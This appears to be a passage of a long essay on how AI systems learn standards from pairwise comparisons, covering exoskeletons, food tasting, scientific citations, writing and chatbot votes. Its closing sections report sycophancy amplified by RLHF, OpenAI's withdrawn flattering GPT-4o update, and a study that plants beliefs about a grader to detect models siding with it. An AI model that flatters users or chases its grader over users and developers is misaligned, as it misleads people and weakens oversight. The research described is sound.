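*Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting* (2026) similarly points out that a robot can complete a lift while exceeding its force limit. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), touch sensors helped a robot most when it had no wrist camera and the task involved a lot of contact. Vision guided the hand to the object, and touch registered what happened next. These results come from one robot and one training run, but they fit the other results.

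A developer could display a force reading beside each video, much as OpenAI added white lines to help judges estimate depth. Judges would then have to know how much force is right for a peach, and a person who can pick one up without bruising it may not know the number.

A person touched by a robot can feel the force directly. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, built a system for robots that help to wash people in bed, with touch sensors along the robot's arm. The person names a part of the body and asks for more or less force, by a little or a lot, rather than choosing between two ways of being washed. The system treats "My stomach hurts a bit" as a request for slightly less force at the abdomen. If the robot distinguishes eight parts of the body, such a remark is one of 32 possible messages and can carry up to five bits, while a comparison carries at most one.

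The extra information matters because every further trial risks hurting the person. After each complaint, the robot therefore moves away and tests changes in a simulation of the situation before touching the person again. Madan and colleagues also warn that what people say they will find comfortable can differ from what they find comfortable in practice, so asking in advance is not enough.

### The first lens or the second

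An eye test uses comparisons to draw on a sensation that only the patient has. The patient cannot describe the blur precisely enough for anyone to calculate a lens, so the optician holds up one lens, then another, and asks which makes the letters clearer.

Suppose the right lens strength is one of the 49 values between −6 and +6 dioptres, the unit of lens power, in steps of a quarter. Each answer can rule out about half of the remaining values, so six well-chosen pairs are enough to find it if the patient makes no mistakes. Opticians usually start from a machine's estimate and stop when the two lenses look the same. They also know that short-sighted patients, especially young ones, may prefer a lens that is slightly too strong because it makes the letters look smaller and blacker.

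At the end, the optician has a prescription but still doesn't know what the patient's blur looks like.

Hearing-aid researchers have used pairwise comparisons for nearly half a century, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*. Listeners find them easy and have to remember very little sound. In one study the review describes, 20 people compared two amplification settings.

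Listeners differ in how much background noise they want removed. When people compared noise-reduction settings in *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, their preferences fell into three clusters. Few clinics find out which cluster a patient belongs to, however. The paper cites a survey of 251 audiologists, in which 58% used the manufacturer's default for noise reduction and 38% relied on their own expertise. Pairwise comparisons take too long for a clinic, since comparing ten settings requires 45 pairs.

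A program that learns from each answer can work with fewer answers. In *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization*, Ni, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2022) modelled each user's preferences and adjusted the hearing aid to match. Ten people with hearing loss compared the result with the standard fitting and, on average, preferred the personalized one.

### Walking in an exoskeleton

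The Atalante exoskeleton is a motorised frame that does all the walking for its wearer, so engineers cannot judge its comfort by how much energy the wearer uses. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) asked the wearers instead. Three able-bodied people each tried 20 walks with steps between 8 and 18 centimetres long. After each walk, they said whether they liked it more or less than the previous one. They compared only two walks at a time because they had trouble remembering more. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step.

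For each of the three wearers, the program then chose three step lengths that it expected the wearer to rank high, middle and low. The wearers tried them without knowing which was which, and all three ranked them as predicted. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 216.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, increased the number of adjustable features from one or two to six, including step width, step duration and pelvis tilt. With ten values for each feature, there are a million possible walks, and picking out one takes about 20 bits of information. Each of six users made at most 29 comparisons. That can be enough only because the program is built on the assumption that similar walks feel similar, so each answer also provides information about neighbouring walks. The users' suggestions,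 up to 30 each, helped too.

To test the result, the researchers had each user compare the predicted best walk with four random ones, without announcing that the test had begun. Four users preferred the predicted walk every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. The total was 20 out of 24, and choosing at random would do at least that well less than once in a thousand attempts. The method seems to have failed for the user who preferred the predicted walk only once.

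The users also had opposite preferences. Some walks keep the body's weight over the feet throughout, while others let it swing further ahead, as people usually do. A measure that scores the second kind higher predicted all of one user's choices but only one in eight of another's. The opposite measure predicted all of the other user's choices. As with the violinists, pooling their comparisons would have hidden this disagreement.

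Later studies fitted exoskeletons that assist the wearer's own walking. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used 12 treadmill comparisons per wearer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used 20 comparisons to set six features of the push at the hip. Their five users preferred the result to a random setting 90.7% of the time. However, a random setting is a weak baseline, and users chose the fitted setting less often when the random one resembled it. A comparison with another person's fitted setting would have better shown how much personal fitting helped.

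In that study, the best setting varied with the person and the walking speed, so a program that ignores speed would mix together preferences that apply at different speeds. Baek, Park and Kim (2026) measured the effect of this problem of unrecorded circumstances in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*. Six people made 100 comparisons of ankle assistance at each of three speeds. Six people, three of whom had also done the ankle study, made 25 comparisons of elbow assistance in each of five conditions, which differed in the weight they lifted and how much they had exercised beforehand. They also said whether each setting was acceptable.

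Baek and colleagues then tested how well a program could estimate each person's preferences from only five trials per condition. The figures are correlations between these estimates and those made from all of that person's data, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| How the program treated the conditions | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them and pooled all the answers | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Learned each condition separately | 0.64 | 0.48 |
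| Recorded them and assumed that similar conditions call for similar settings | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Recording the conditions therefore helped, and so did knowing which conditions were similar. The second benefit depends on preferences changing gradually from one condition to the next. In simulations where they changed abruptly, sharing answers between conditions gave worse results than learning each condition separately.

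Having to try each setting physically also limits how many comparisons researchers can collect. The judges of Hopper's backflips made at least 15 comparisons a minute. The users in the hip study needed about 20 minutes for 20 comparisons and a short test, so 900 comparisons would have taken them about 15 hours of walking. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey, gives the time required as the main reason few researchers have used comparisons to train more complex controllers. It adds that testing two settings on a person in the same state is difficult. By the second walk, the wearer may be more tired or more used to the machine.

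The program ends up with a setting that suits one wearer, usually at one speed. It has not learned how the exoskeleton feels or how to fit exoskeletons in general, and it has to collect new comparisons for each new wearer.

### Foods that the model cannot taste

Food developers cannot rank recipes on a scale the way opticians rank lenses by strength, because ingredients affect one another and people have to taste the food to judge it. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict those judgments, using more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods in 24 categories, such as burgers and cheeses. For each of 935 pairs from the same category, a model had to predict which food people found more similar to the animal product it imitates.

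The tasters rated each food by itself rather than comparing foods directly, and the researchers worked out the winner of each pair from the average ratings. The averaging matters because individual tasters hardly agreed, scoring 0.077 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet rankings based on two halves of the panel matched fairly well, and from this the researchers estimated that a model could reach at most about 82.5% accuracy. Averaging brought out a standard that was barely visible in any one person's judgments, as it did with the essays that teachers compared.

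| Who or what predicted the panel's average | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A typical taster | 65.0% |
| Three tasters together | 68.5% |
| Five tasters together | 72.5% |
| The best model, on pairs that individual tasters had tried | 66.1% |
| The best model, on all 935 pairs | 68.3% |
| Approximate ceiling | 82.5% |

The best model, which had no experience of taste, did about as well as a person who had tasted both foods. This is partly because the tasters were reporting their own impressions, which are a poor guide to the average, while the model's task was to predict the average. The model's performance was about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

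Most of this success was possible without the panel's verdicts. The best model combined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the panel's ratings. Without training on those ratings, Gemini was right 65.4% of the time using the ingredients, nutrition facts and photographs. The Bradley–Terry model alone was right 61.0% of the time, and adding it to Gemini raised accuracy by about three points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Gemini more likely relied on what people have written about food in general than on reviews of these products, since hiding the brands lowered its accuracy by only half a point.

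Thomas and colleagues tried three programs that predict whether a single molecule tastes sweet, bitter, sour or savoury, with accuracies from 84% to 90%. These chemical predictions did not supply the missing information either, and the more accurate programs were no better at ranking foods. The researchers conclude that text and images cannot fully capture texture, taste or smell, and that better models of chemical mixtures are essential.

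*FoodSense* (Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues, 2026) collected 66,842 assessments of food pictures, in which people rated the likely taste, smell, texture and sound. In more than nine cases out of ten, people thought they could tell from the picture. Individuals again agreed little, but averages over about 21 people were fairly reliable. None of them had eaten the food, so a model trained on these ratings learns what people expect from the look of a dish. If a cake looked beautiful but tasted of soap, the model would make the same mistake as the raters, and more photographs would not solve this.

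*The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste*, an essay by a machine learning researcher in food science, argues that instruments can't replace human tasters. In the standard texture test, a machine squeezes a sample twice and turns the two peaks of resistance into figures for "springiness", "chewiness" and so on. According to the essay, only one of these figures, hardness, corresponds to anything an ordinary eater notices. Instruments can also measure the thickness of liquids and the crispness of dry foods reasonably well, but hardly anything else that people enjoy about eating.

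Flavour depends even more on circumstances. Fish sauce tastes different in beer than in a Thai curry. People like or dislike the same smell depending on whether it is labelled Parmesan or vomit, and a sensor that recorded every molecule would still not detect the label.

The essay relies more on its writer's experience than on data, and it goes too far in treating a working copy of the human senses as the only alternative to asking people. The models in *TasteBench* predicted some of the panel's verdicts without one, and they are already useful for deciding what to cook. IFT's *Can AI Predict Deliciousness?* reports that the panel's top-ranked food was among a model's top three in 67% of categories, compared with about 36% for a random choice. Still, the essay's practical advice is to make a lot of food and ask people about it, which is the method that worked for lenses and exoskeletons.

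IFT also describes a trial of that method on a plant-based yogurt, with ratings in place of comparisons. An algorithm proposed three recipes, a panel rated them for qualities such as creaminess and tanginess, and the algorithm used the ratings to propose three more. After ten rounds it came within 1% of the target, while a food scientist with the same 40 hours came within 15%. This was a single contest, and Patnaik wants more trials before generalising. The algorithm couldn't measure creaminess itself, so it relied on people tasting every batch.

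## Machines trained on comparisons of expert and artistic work

Readers of research papers and stories react mostly to text, which a language model can read in full, whereas people who judge food or exoskeletons react to sensations that the learner never receives. So if a model can't learn readers' standards from comparisons, the cause can't be that it lacks taste or touch.

### Citations as verdicts

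Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, turned scientists' choices of which papers to cite into pairwise comparisons, which scientists seldom make themselves. They took 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same specialty and about the same date. The more cited paper counted as the winner if it led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

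The researchers then trained language models to read the two titles and abstracts, write out some reasoning and pick the more cited paper. They tested each model on new pairs with wider gaps. They showed it every pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for the best of these models.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
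|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, physics papers only | 64.4% | 81.2% |
| The same physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations, biology papers (a field absent from training) | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

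Some smaller models gained much more, but one of them started at 5.3%. A score that far below random guessing suggests that it usually picked the same position whichever paper was there, and that part of its gain came from no longer doing so. The peer-review pairs were also unusually easy, because each matched a paper from the top tenth of submissions to a machine learning conference with one from the bottom tenth, after the researchers had removed papers on which reviewers were unsure or disagreed.

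Training the judge only on computer science papers improved its accuracy on physics papers by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points when the training included physics. The two fields therefore share some of what makes a paper influential. Other factors are probably particular to physics, although the smaller gain could also reflect the size of the computer science set, which was only about a tenth as large as the set that included physics.

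Tong and colleagues next used a small trained judge to train a second model to propose research. Given the title and abstract of a recent paper, this model suggests several follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and the idea's reward is its share of wins. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on the citation data, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations. Nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out.

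### Standards and fashions

A paper on a popular topic collects citations whether or not it is good, and scientists also cite papers to refute them. Some of Tong and colleagues' checks reduce this problem. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, so the author's fame could not decide the result. In another 245 pairs, the papers covered closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

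The peer-review result is also encouraging, because reviewers usually score a paper before many people have cited it. But reviewers follow fashions too, and training on citations also improved predictions of online attention, which the researchers distinguish from quality. The results on papers from 2025 could also reflect fashion, since many fashions last longer than a year. A better test would use papers whose reputations changed, such as ones that hardly anybody cited for a decade but that the field now relies on. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their data may undervalue such papers.

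Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations build up over years and depend partly on a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They instead trained models on journals' decisions to accept papers, which come earlier. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its question and theory but left out its methods, results, authors and journal. Models trained on a few thousand labelled pitches per field then had to predict the tier of new pitches.

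Random guessing among the four tiers would be right 25% of the time. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, while 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually and scored 41.6% by majority vote. This comparison favours the model because it had been trained on journal tiers, while the editors had to guess a journal's decision without the methods and results available to the journal.

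Journal tiers also reflect fashions, and Gong and colleagues have some evidence of how quickly these change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on pitches from articles published after June 2025, while the same model trained on more recent articles scored 58.3%. Training on the older labels led the model to call about 50% too many pitches exceptional. The researchers think journals have become harder to get into while their idea of good work has changed little. The older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

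### Choosing experiments by their results

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided the question of whose preferences to trust by scoring solutions on how well they worked. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, including selecting training data for language models. The model being tested chose each experiment and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the benchmark.

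If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model counts as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for that efficiency figure is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because results varied greatly between problems. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

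A benchmark based on preferences could not have detected this. TASTE scores models against experienced researchers' preferences, so a model that chose better than the researchers would lose a point. A model trained to match such preferences would likewise be penalized for every choice that was better than the experts'.

TasteVal can detect better choices because a program can score every solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring rule from the models on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had been able to see their scores, and four problems are too few to be sure that the drop was real. Developers need human comparisons mainly for problems that have no such score, so TasteVal's main result may not carry over to them.

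The benchmark also leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of what scientists mean by taste. Neither the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified nor the experts' solutions contained any component new to the literature.

The experts still had one clear advantage in handling random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Repeating a run usually changes nothing, so by Zhao, Dai and Awasthi's theorem, training on comparisons can undervalue the habit.

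### Edited paragraphs and imitated authors

When a professional writer corrects a paragraph, the original and corrected versions form a pair in which the corrected one is preferred. The pair is informative because the versions differ only where the writer saw something to change. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professionals had edited. The data also included scores out of ten for each paragraph before and after editing.

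The best reward model matched 74% of 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five collections, four of them judged by experts. Leading language models not trained on such judgments did little better than chance. One rated an AI-written paragraph above a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, citing the paragraph's emotional depth.

The reward model may have learned to recognise AI prose instead of good prose, because the winner in its training data was always the version that a person had worked on. This would have helped on many of the test pairs, since only 300 of them compared two human texts. A further test is more convincing because all of its texts were written by AI, so the reward model couldn't succeed by picking the human one. The researchers had a model produce several revisions of an AI-written draft, and the reward model chose among them. Nine experienced writers agreed with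 its preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores for the texts differed by more than a point.

Using a reward model this way improves the text but not the model that drafts it. The quality of the result depends on whether one of the drafting model's revisions happens to be good.

Demonstrations have achieved more than this. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers with postgraduate training and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples in their prompts, expert judges preferred the human imitations in 82.7% of blind comparisons. After the researchers trained models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions 62% of the time. The models learned an author's style from many thousands of sentences, without anyone having to say which were good.

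In the same experiment, 131 non-expert judges preferred the AI writing throughout, including the versions the experts had rejected. A reward model trained on the non-experts' choices would have steered the models away from what the experts valued.

A smaller study, *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), also relied on demonstrations. Its system builds a library of writing skills from novels. Five readers, two of whom wrote the paper, preferred scripts written with the library to scripts written without it in 49 of 75 blind judgments.

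### What the novice left out

Experts tend not to mention the things that every expert does. Comparing an expert's work with a novice's can reveal these things, because the novice doesn't do them yet.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, applied this idea to mathematics tutoring. They used conversations in which a primary-school pupil had made a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their method in three steps. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to describe how the experts think. They only prompted the model and did not train it on the replies as preferences.

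The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave most of them one of four guides, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. The results cover 456 of these novices. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

| Guide that the novices read | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|
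| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own account, in three steps | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in any format | −0.09 |

Only the last guide, which combined the conversations with a free format, did better than the experts' own account. The guide restricted to three steps and the guide written without conversations did not, so neither the conversations nor a free format was enough alone. But the novices in each group read a single version of their guide, so some of the difference may be due to the wording of one document.

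GPT-4o's guide improved on the experts' account in caring, with no clear difference in usefulness. Its first step was to acknowledge the pupil's effort. In the experts' account, encouragement was one of ten options within a step, where a novice could easily overlook it. Encouragement looks like relational tacit knowledge, because the experts practised it without making it a rule, but the rule can be stated in a sentence and appears in general advice for tutors. In a related test, GPT-4o's own replies were about as good overall when it followed a college's general tips on correcting students as when it followed the guide based on the conversations. The replies based on the tips were more caring but less useful.

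GPT-4o scored the replies using its own guide, which might have biased the scores, but another company's model gave similar results. GPT-4o's scores for a sample of 40 replies also mostly followed those of eight experienced tutors, with correlations of 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether the pupils would have learned more.

Cho and colleagues also can't say whether the experts' replies alone would have produced as good a guide, because every set of conversations included the novices' replies too. The novices' replies probably helped in the same way as the loaves made with weak flour.

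### Turning preferences back into principles

Other researchers try to put into words what a reward model has learned. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start with copies of a language model saved at successive stages of its training. A second model reads their answers, describes how they changed, and proposes an objective that would explain the change, such as conciseness. The program adds the proposal that most improves its predictions of the reward model's scores, then finds the answers whose scores it still predicts worst and repeats the process.

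Suppose a reward model rewards brevity and, to a lesser extent, politeness. The program will probably find brevity first. The worst remaining errors will include short, rude answers that scored lower than brevity alone would predict, and these should lead the program to politeness. It produces a weighted list of objectives in ordinary language. Other language models check that each description is clear enough to use for scoring answers.

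In tests on widely used reward models, such lists accounted for more than 90% of the reward. One list included a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, which the developers of a safety system would want to know about.

This suggests that much of what reward models learn from judges can be stated, though the stated version may not contain the whole standard. An objective such as "logical flow" predicts scores only because another language model can recognise logical flow in an answer. Someone without that ability could not use the list, as Collins's argument about rules implies. The method also describes the reward model, so it can't recover anything the reward model failed to learn from the judges.

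### Rubrics and examples

If a standard can be stated, developers could skip the comparisons and give the model a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Gong and colleagues gave 11 leading models a rubric for sorting management research pitches into tiers, based on experts' criteria of originality and usefulness. On average, these models put 31.1% of pitches in the right tier, against 55% to 59% for models trained on labelled examples. Six never used the lowest tier, and one put 87% of pitches in a single tier.

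Another test suggests that the problem is narrower than rubrics being unable to convey the standard. Untrained models could often tell which of two pitches was better, but they didn't know how good a pitch had to be to count as exceptional. When asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training on labelled pitches and 84.3% afterwards. Three newer models without such training scored between 74% and 79%. Similarly, the editors' agreement was close to chance on the exact tier (0.05, where 1 is perfect) but moderate on the order (0.31).

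Labelled examples, such as the cotton trade's boxes of samples, can show where one tier ends and the next begins, but comparisons between two new items cannot.

In some experiments on creative writing, written principles have worked better than preference pairs. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* compares a reward model trained on preference pairs with a language model that judges by written principles. Training with the principle-based judge produced better writing and needed less human-labelled data. However, the preference pairs came from a system of AI agents, so the reward model had no direct access to human writers' tacit standards.

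*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests automated judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for length and factual accuracy. Standard reward models, which produce a score directly, agreed with the human choice 52.7% of the time, barely above chance. Reward models that first wrote out their reasoning agreed 81.8% of the time. The standard models apparently relied largely on differences in length and accuracy, which the matching removed.

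Written reasoning had the opposite effect in Gong and colleagues' study, where a model trained to reason before choosing a tier scored 40.3%, well below the models trained to give the tier directly. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Reasoning can help a judge notice what distinguishes two stories, but it doesn't establish where the boundary lies between a strong pitch and an exceptional one.

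*UniCreative* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its reward model writes new criteria for each request and uses them to compare two texts, so a limerick and a ghost story don't have to meet the same rubric. Its judgments were close to those of experts. None of these studies gave the same experts' standard to one model as a rubric and to another as a set of choices, which would be the most direct comparison.

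### Teaching or selecting

Language models learn from a vast number of papers, reviews and arguments about good writing before anyone trains them on comparisons. The comparisons might teach a model a new standard, or they might only select one that it had already learned from text but was not applying.

Several results support selection. GPT-5.4, with no training on the citation pairs, judged 81.6% of them correctly, 1.1 percentage points below Tong and colleagues' best judge. It seems to have learned from general text most of what a smaller model learned from 720,341 comparisons, though it may have recognised some papers that were already well known. The untrained judge also produced most of the improvement in research ideas, and untrained models could tell which of two management pitches was better.

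The small amount of information in the labels also supports selection. The management models learned from 4,479 labels, each naming one of four tiers and so carrying at most two bits. Together, the labels hold at most about as much information as 1,100 characters of plain text, or one long paragraph. Nobody could explain good management research in one paragraph to a reader who knew nothing about research, so training must have relied on distinctions that the models could already make.

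Preference training can also change how a model writes while leaving its preferences between pieces of writing almost unchanged. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) follows two families of small language models through training that ended by adjusting them directly on comparisons. The trained models wrote much more predictable stories, but when they picked the better of two stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. Story length and the order of the two stories did affect their choices more than before. When picking the more creative story, they no longer reliably chose a story over the same words in scrambled order.

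Other results are hard to explain by selection alone. The same model scored 12 points higher on recent management pitches when it was trained on recent labels instead of older ones. Its general training text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the labels, either their dates or their number. The citation judges also kept improving as comparisons increased into the hundreds of thousands. If training had only selected among a few existing standards, a few thousand comparisons should have been enough.

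The most likely explanation is that models learn much of the ranking from text, and learn from labels where the boundaries lie, how strict the community currently is and which qualities matter most in a particular field. This is an inference from studies that were not designed to separate the effects of text and labels.

If comparisons mainly select among standards a model has already learned from text, then much of communities' collective knowledge has been written down, contrary to Collins and Thorne's view that scientists acquire such judgments mainly in conversation. Developers would then need few comparisons for physics or fiction, which people discuss at length in print, but comparisons would work poorly for communities that write little about what they value. If comparisons can also teach a model new standards, they could convey a standard that exists only in conversation, though developers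 would need many more comparisons.

Physicists, social scientists and novelists all publish a great deal, so experiments on their work can't easily distinguish these possibilities. The baker's town would be a better test if nobody there had ever written about bread.

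## What deployed systems have learned from mass comparisons

Companies that run chatbots collect votes from their users. These users far outnumber the editors and writers in the experiments on expert work, and nobody chose them for their expertise. Their votes may reflect both a shared sense of what makes a good answer and whatever they like.

### What wins votes

The research company Prolific studies such votes in a continuing project called HUMAINE. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about a subject they choose, compares them on four qualities, such as communication style, and picks an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers the project up to June 2026, by which time 23,707 people in the UK and US had cast 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that human judges are hard to replace.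 Its *Beyond Technical Evals* advertises the company's "verified participants" as part of what it brings to AI evaluation.

Prolific tried to predict each vote from the two conversations. Its programs used features such as length, hedging and flattery, along with a language model's quality scores, and were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy changed by only about a percentage point when a language model read both conversations and picked the winner itself, even when it also saw the participant's reasons for earlier choices.

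The researchers also had a language model explain votes whose outcome it knew, and it gave plausible reasons, such as that the winner had committed to a recommendation. But when the researchers turned these reasons into features and scored the conversations without revealing who had won, the features made predictions 1.4 points worse. The lists of objectives that Chen and colleagues extracted from reward models did much better, but they explained a program's scores, which are more regular than people's choices.

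Prolific has not yet asked the same people to judge the same conversations twice, so the unpredicted third of votes could be noise or knowledge that the programs failed to extract. A repeat test could settle part of the question. Suppose 32% of pairs have an obvious winner and people choose at random on the other 68%. A perfect program would then predict 32% + 34% = 66% of votes, and people would repeat their own choices equally often. If the uncertainty were spread more evenly across the pairs, with the best possible accuracy still at 66%, people would repeat themselves less often. A repeat rate above 66% would mean that the programs had missed something lasting.

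Prolific suggests another reason for the limit, which is that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in participants' ratings. The closeness of this figure to 66% is probably a coincidence, because the two percentages have different baselines. Guessing gets half of all votes right but explains none of the variation.

To find out what voters reward, Prolific used language models to score each conversation for flattery, length and how well it achieved the user's goal. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were about 2.5 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. The public therefore mostly rewards substance over length or flattery.

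Flattery still earned a smaller reward. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, Prolific found that a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the odds of winning by 12%, which would lift a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. The same increase in achieving the user's goal raised the odds by 28%. Answers that expressed an appropriate amount of doubt did slightly worse than overconfident answers.

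Without an adjustment for which model wrote each answer, flattery seems to raise the odds of winning by 33%. This is higher than the adjusted figure, so the models that flatter more must also win more for other reasons. A learner that ignores which model wrote an answer will attribute those extra wins to flattery. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to flatter, but such models would lower the unadjusted figure.

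Some qualities hardly affected the votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that in an earlier stage of the project, with 28 models, participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Most ordinary conversations probably reveal little about whether a model can be trusted, so people can have a firm standard of trustworthiness that their votes rarely reflect.

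### From a slight preference to a habit

A preference that sways three votes in a hundred sounds harmless. But training does not copy the judges' proportions. It favours whatever scores higher, and a developer's settings determine how far it goes. If agreement with the user is the only thing that distinguishes two kinds of answer, the usual method of training aims for:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(gap / β)

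The gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two kinds of answer, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Training can turn a slight preference among judges into a habit in the model. Suppose judges pick the answer that agrees with the user 53% of the time. The gap is then ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1.2), or 3.3, so a model that used to agree with mistaken users half the time will agree with them 77% of the time. With β at 0.05, it will agree with them 92% of the time.

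*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process more generally. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The paper shows that, at least for small amounts of training, agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. In its computational experiments, such differences in reward were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Developers can do this only if they know that agreement is the problem and can detect it, so the penalty cannot correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

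People may also approve of answers that don't help them. According to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), AI models giving personal advice endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do. In experiments, participants who discussed real conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more eager to keep using the model. If asked to choose between models, they would have preferred the one that gave them worse advice.

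### The withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, but like a comparison it can favour answers that agree with the user. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

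Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, although none tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The testers were connoisseurs in Polanyi's sense. They had absorbed the company's written principles for its models and spent a lot of time talking to each new version. They sensed a fault before anyone had identified it as sycophancy. Their standard was the one OpenAI wanted, but the company gave more weight to users' approval because that could be counted. OpenAI has since committed to letting such impressions block a release even when the measurements look good.

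### Siding with the grader

Suppose one of the baker's apprentices wants to make bread the town will enjoy, and another wants only to win the baker's approval. As long as she judges well, they will bake the same loaves. More comparisons will not reveal which apprentice is which, because they record only her approval. If she ever prefers a loaf the town would dislike, the second apprentice's loaves will match the record better.

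Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such learners apart by changing what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader favored one thing and the model's users or developers favored the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy did what it believed the grader favored, the model was following the grader.

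The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Most of the documents were about trivial programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the versions differed comparatively little.

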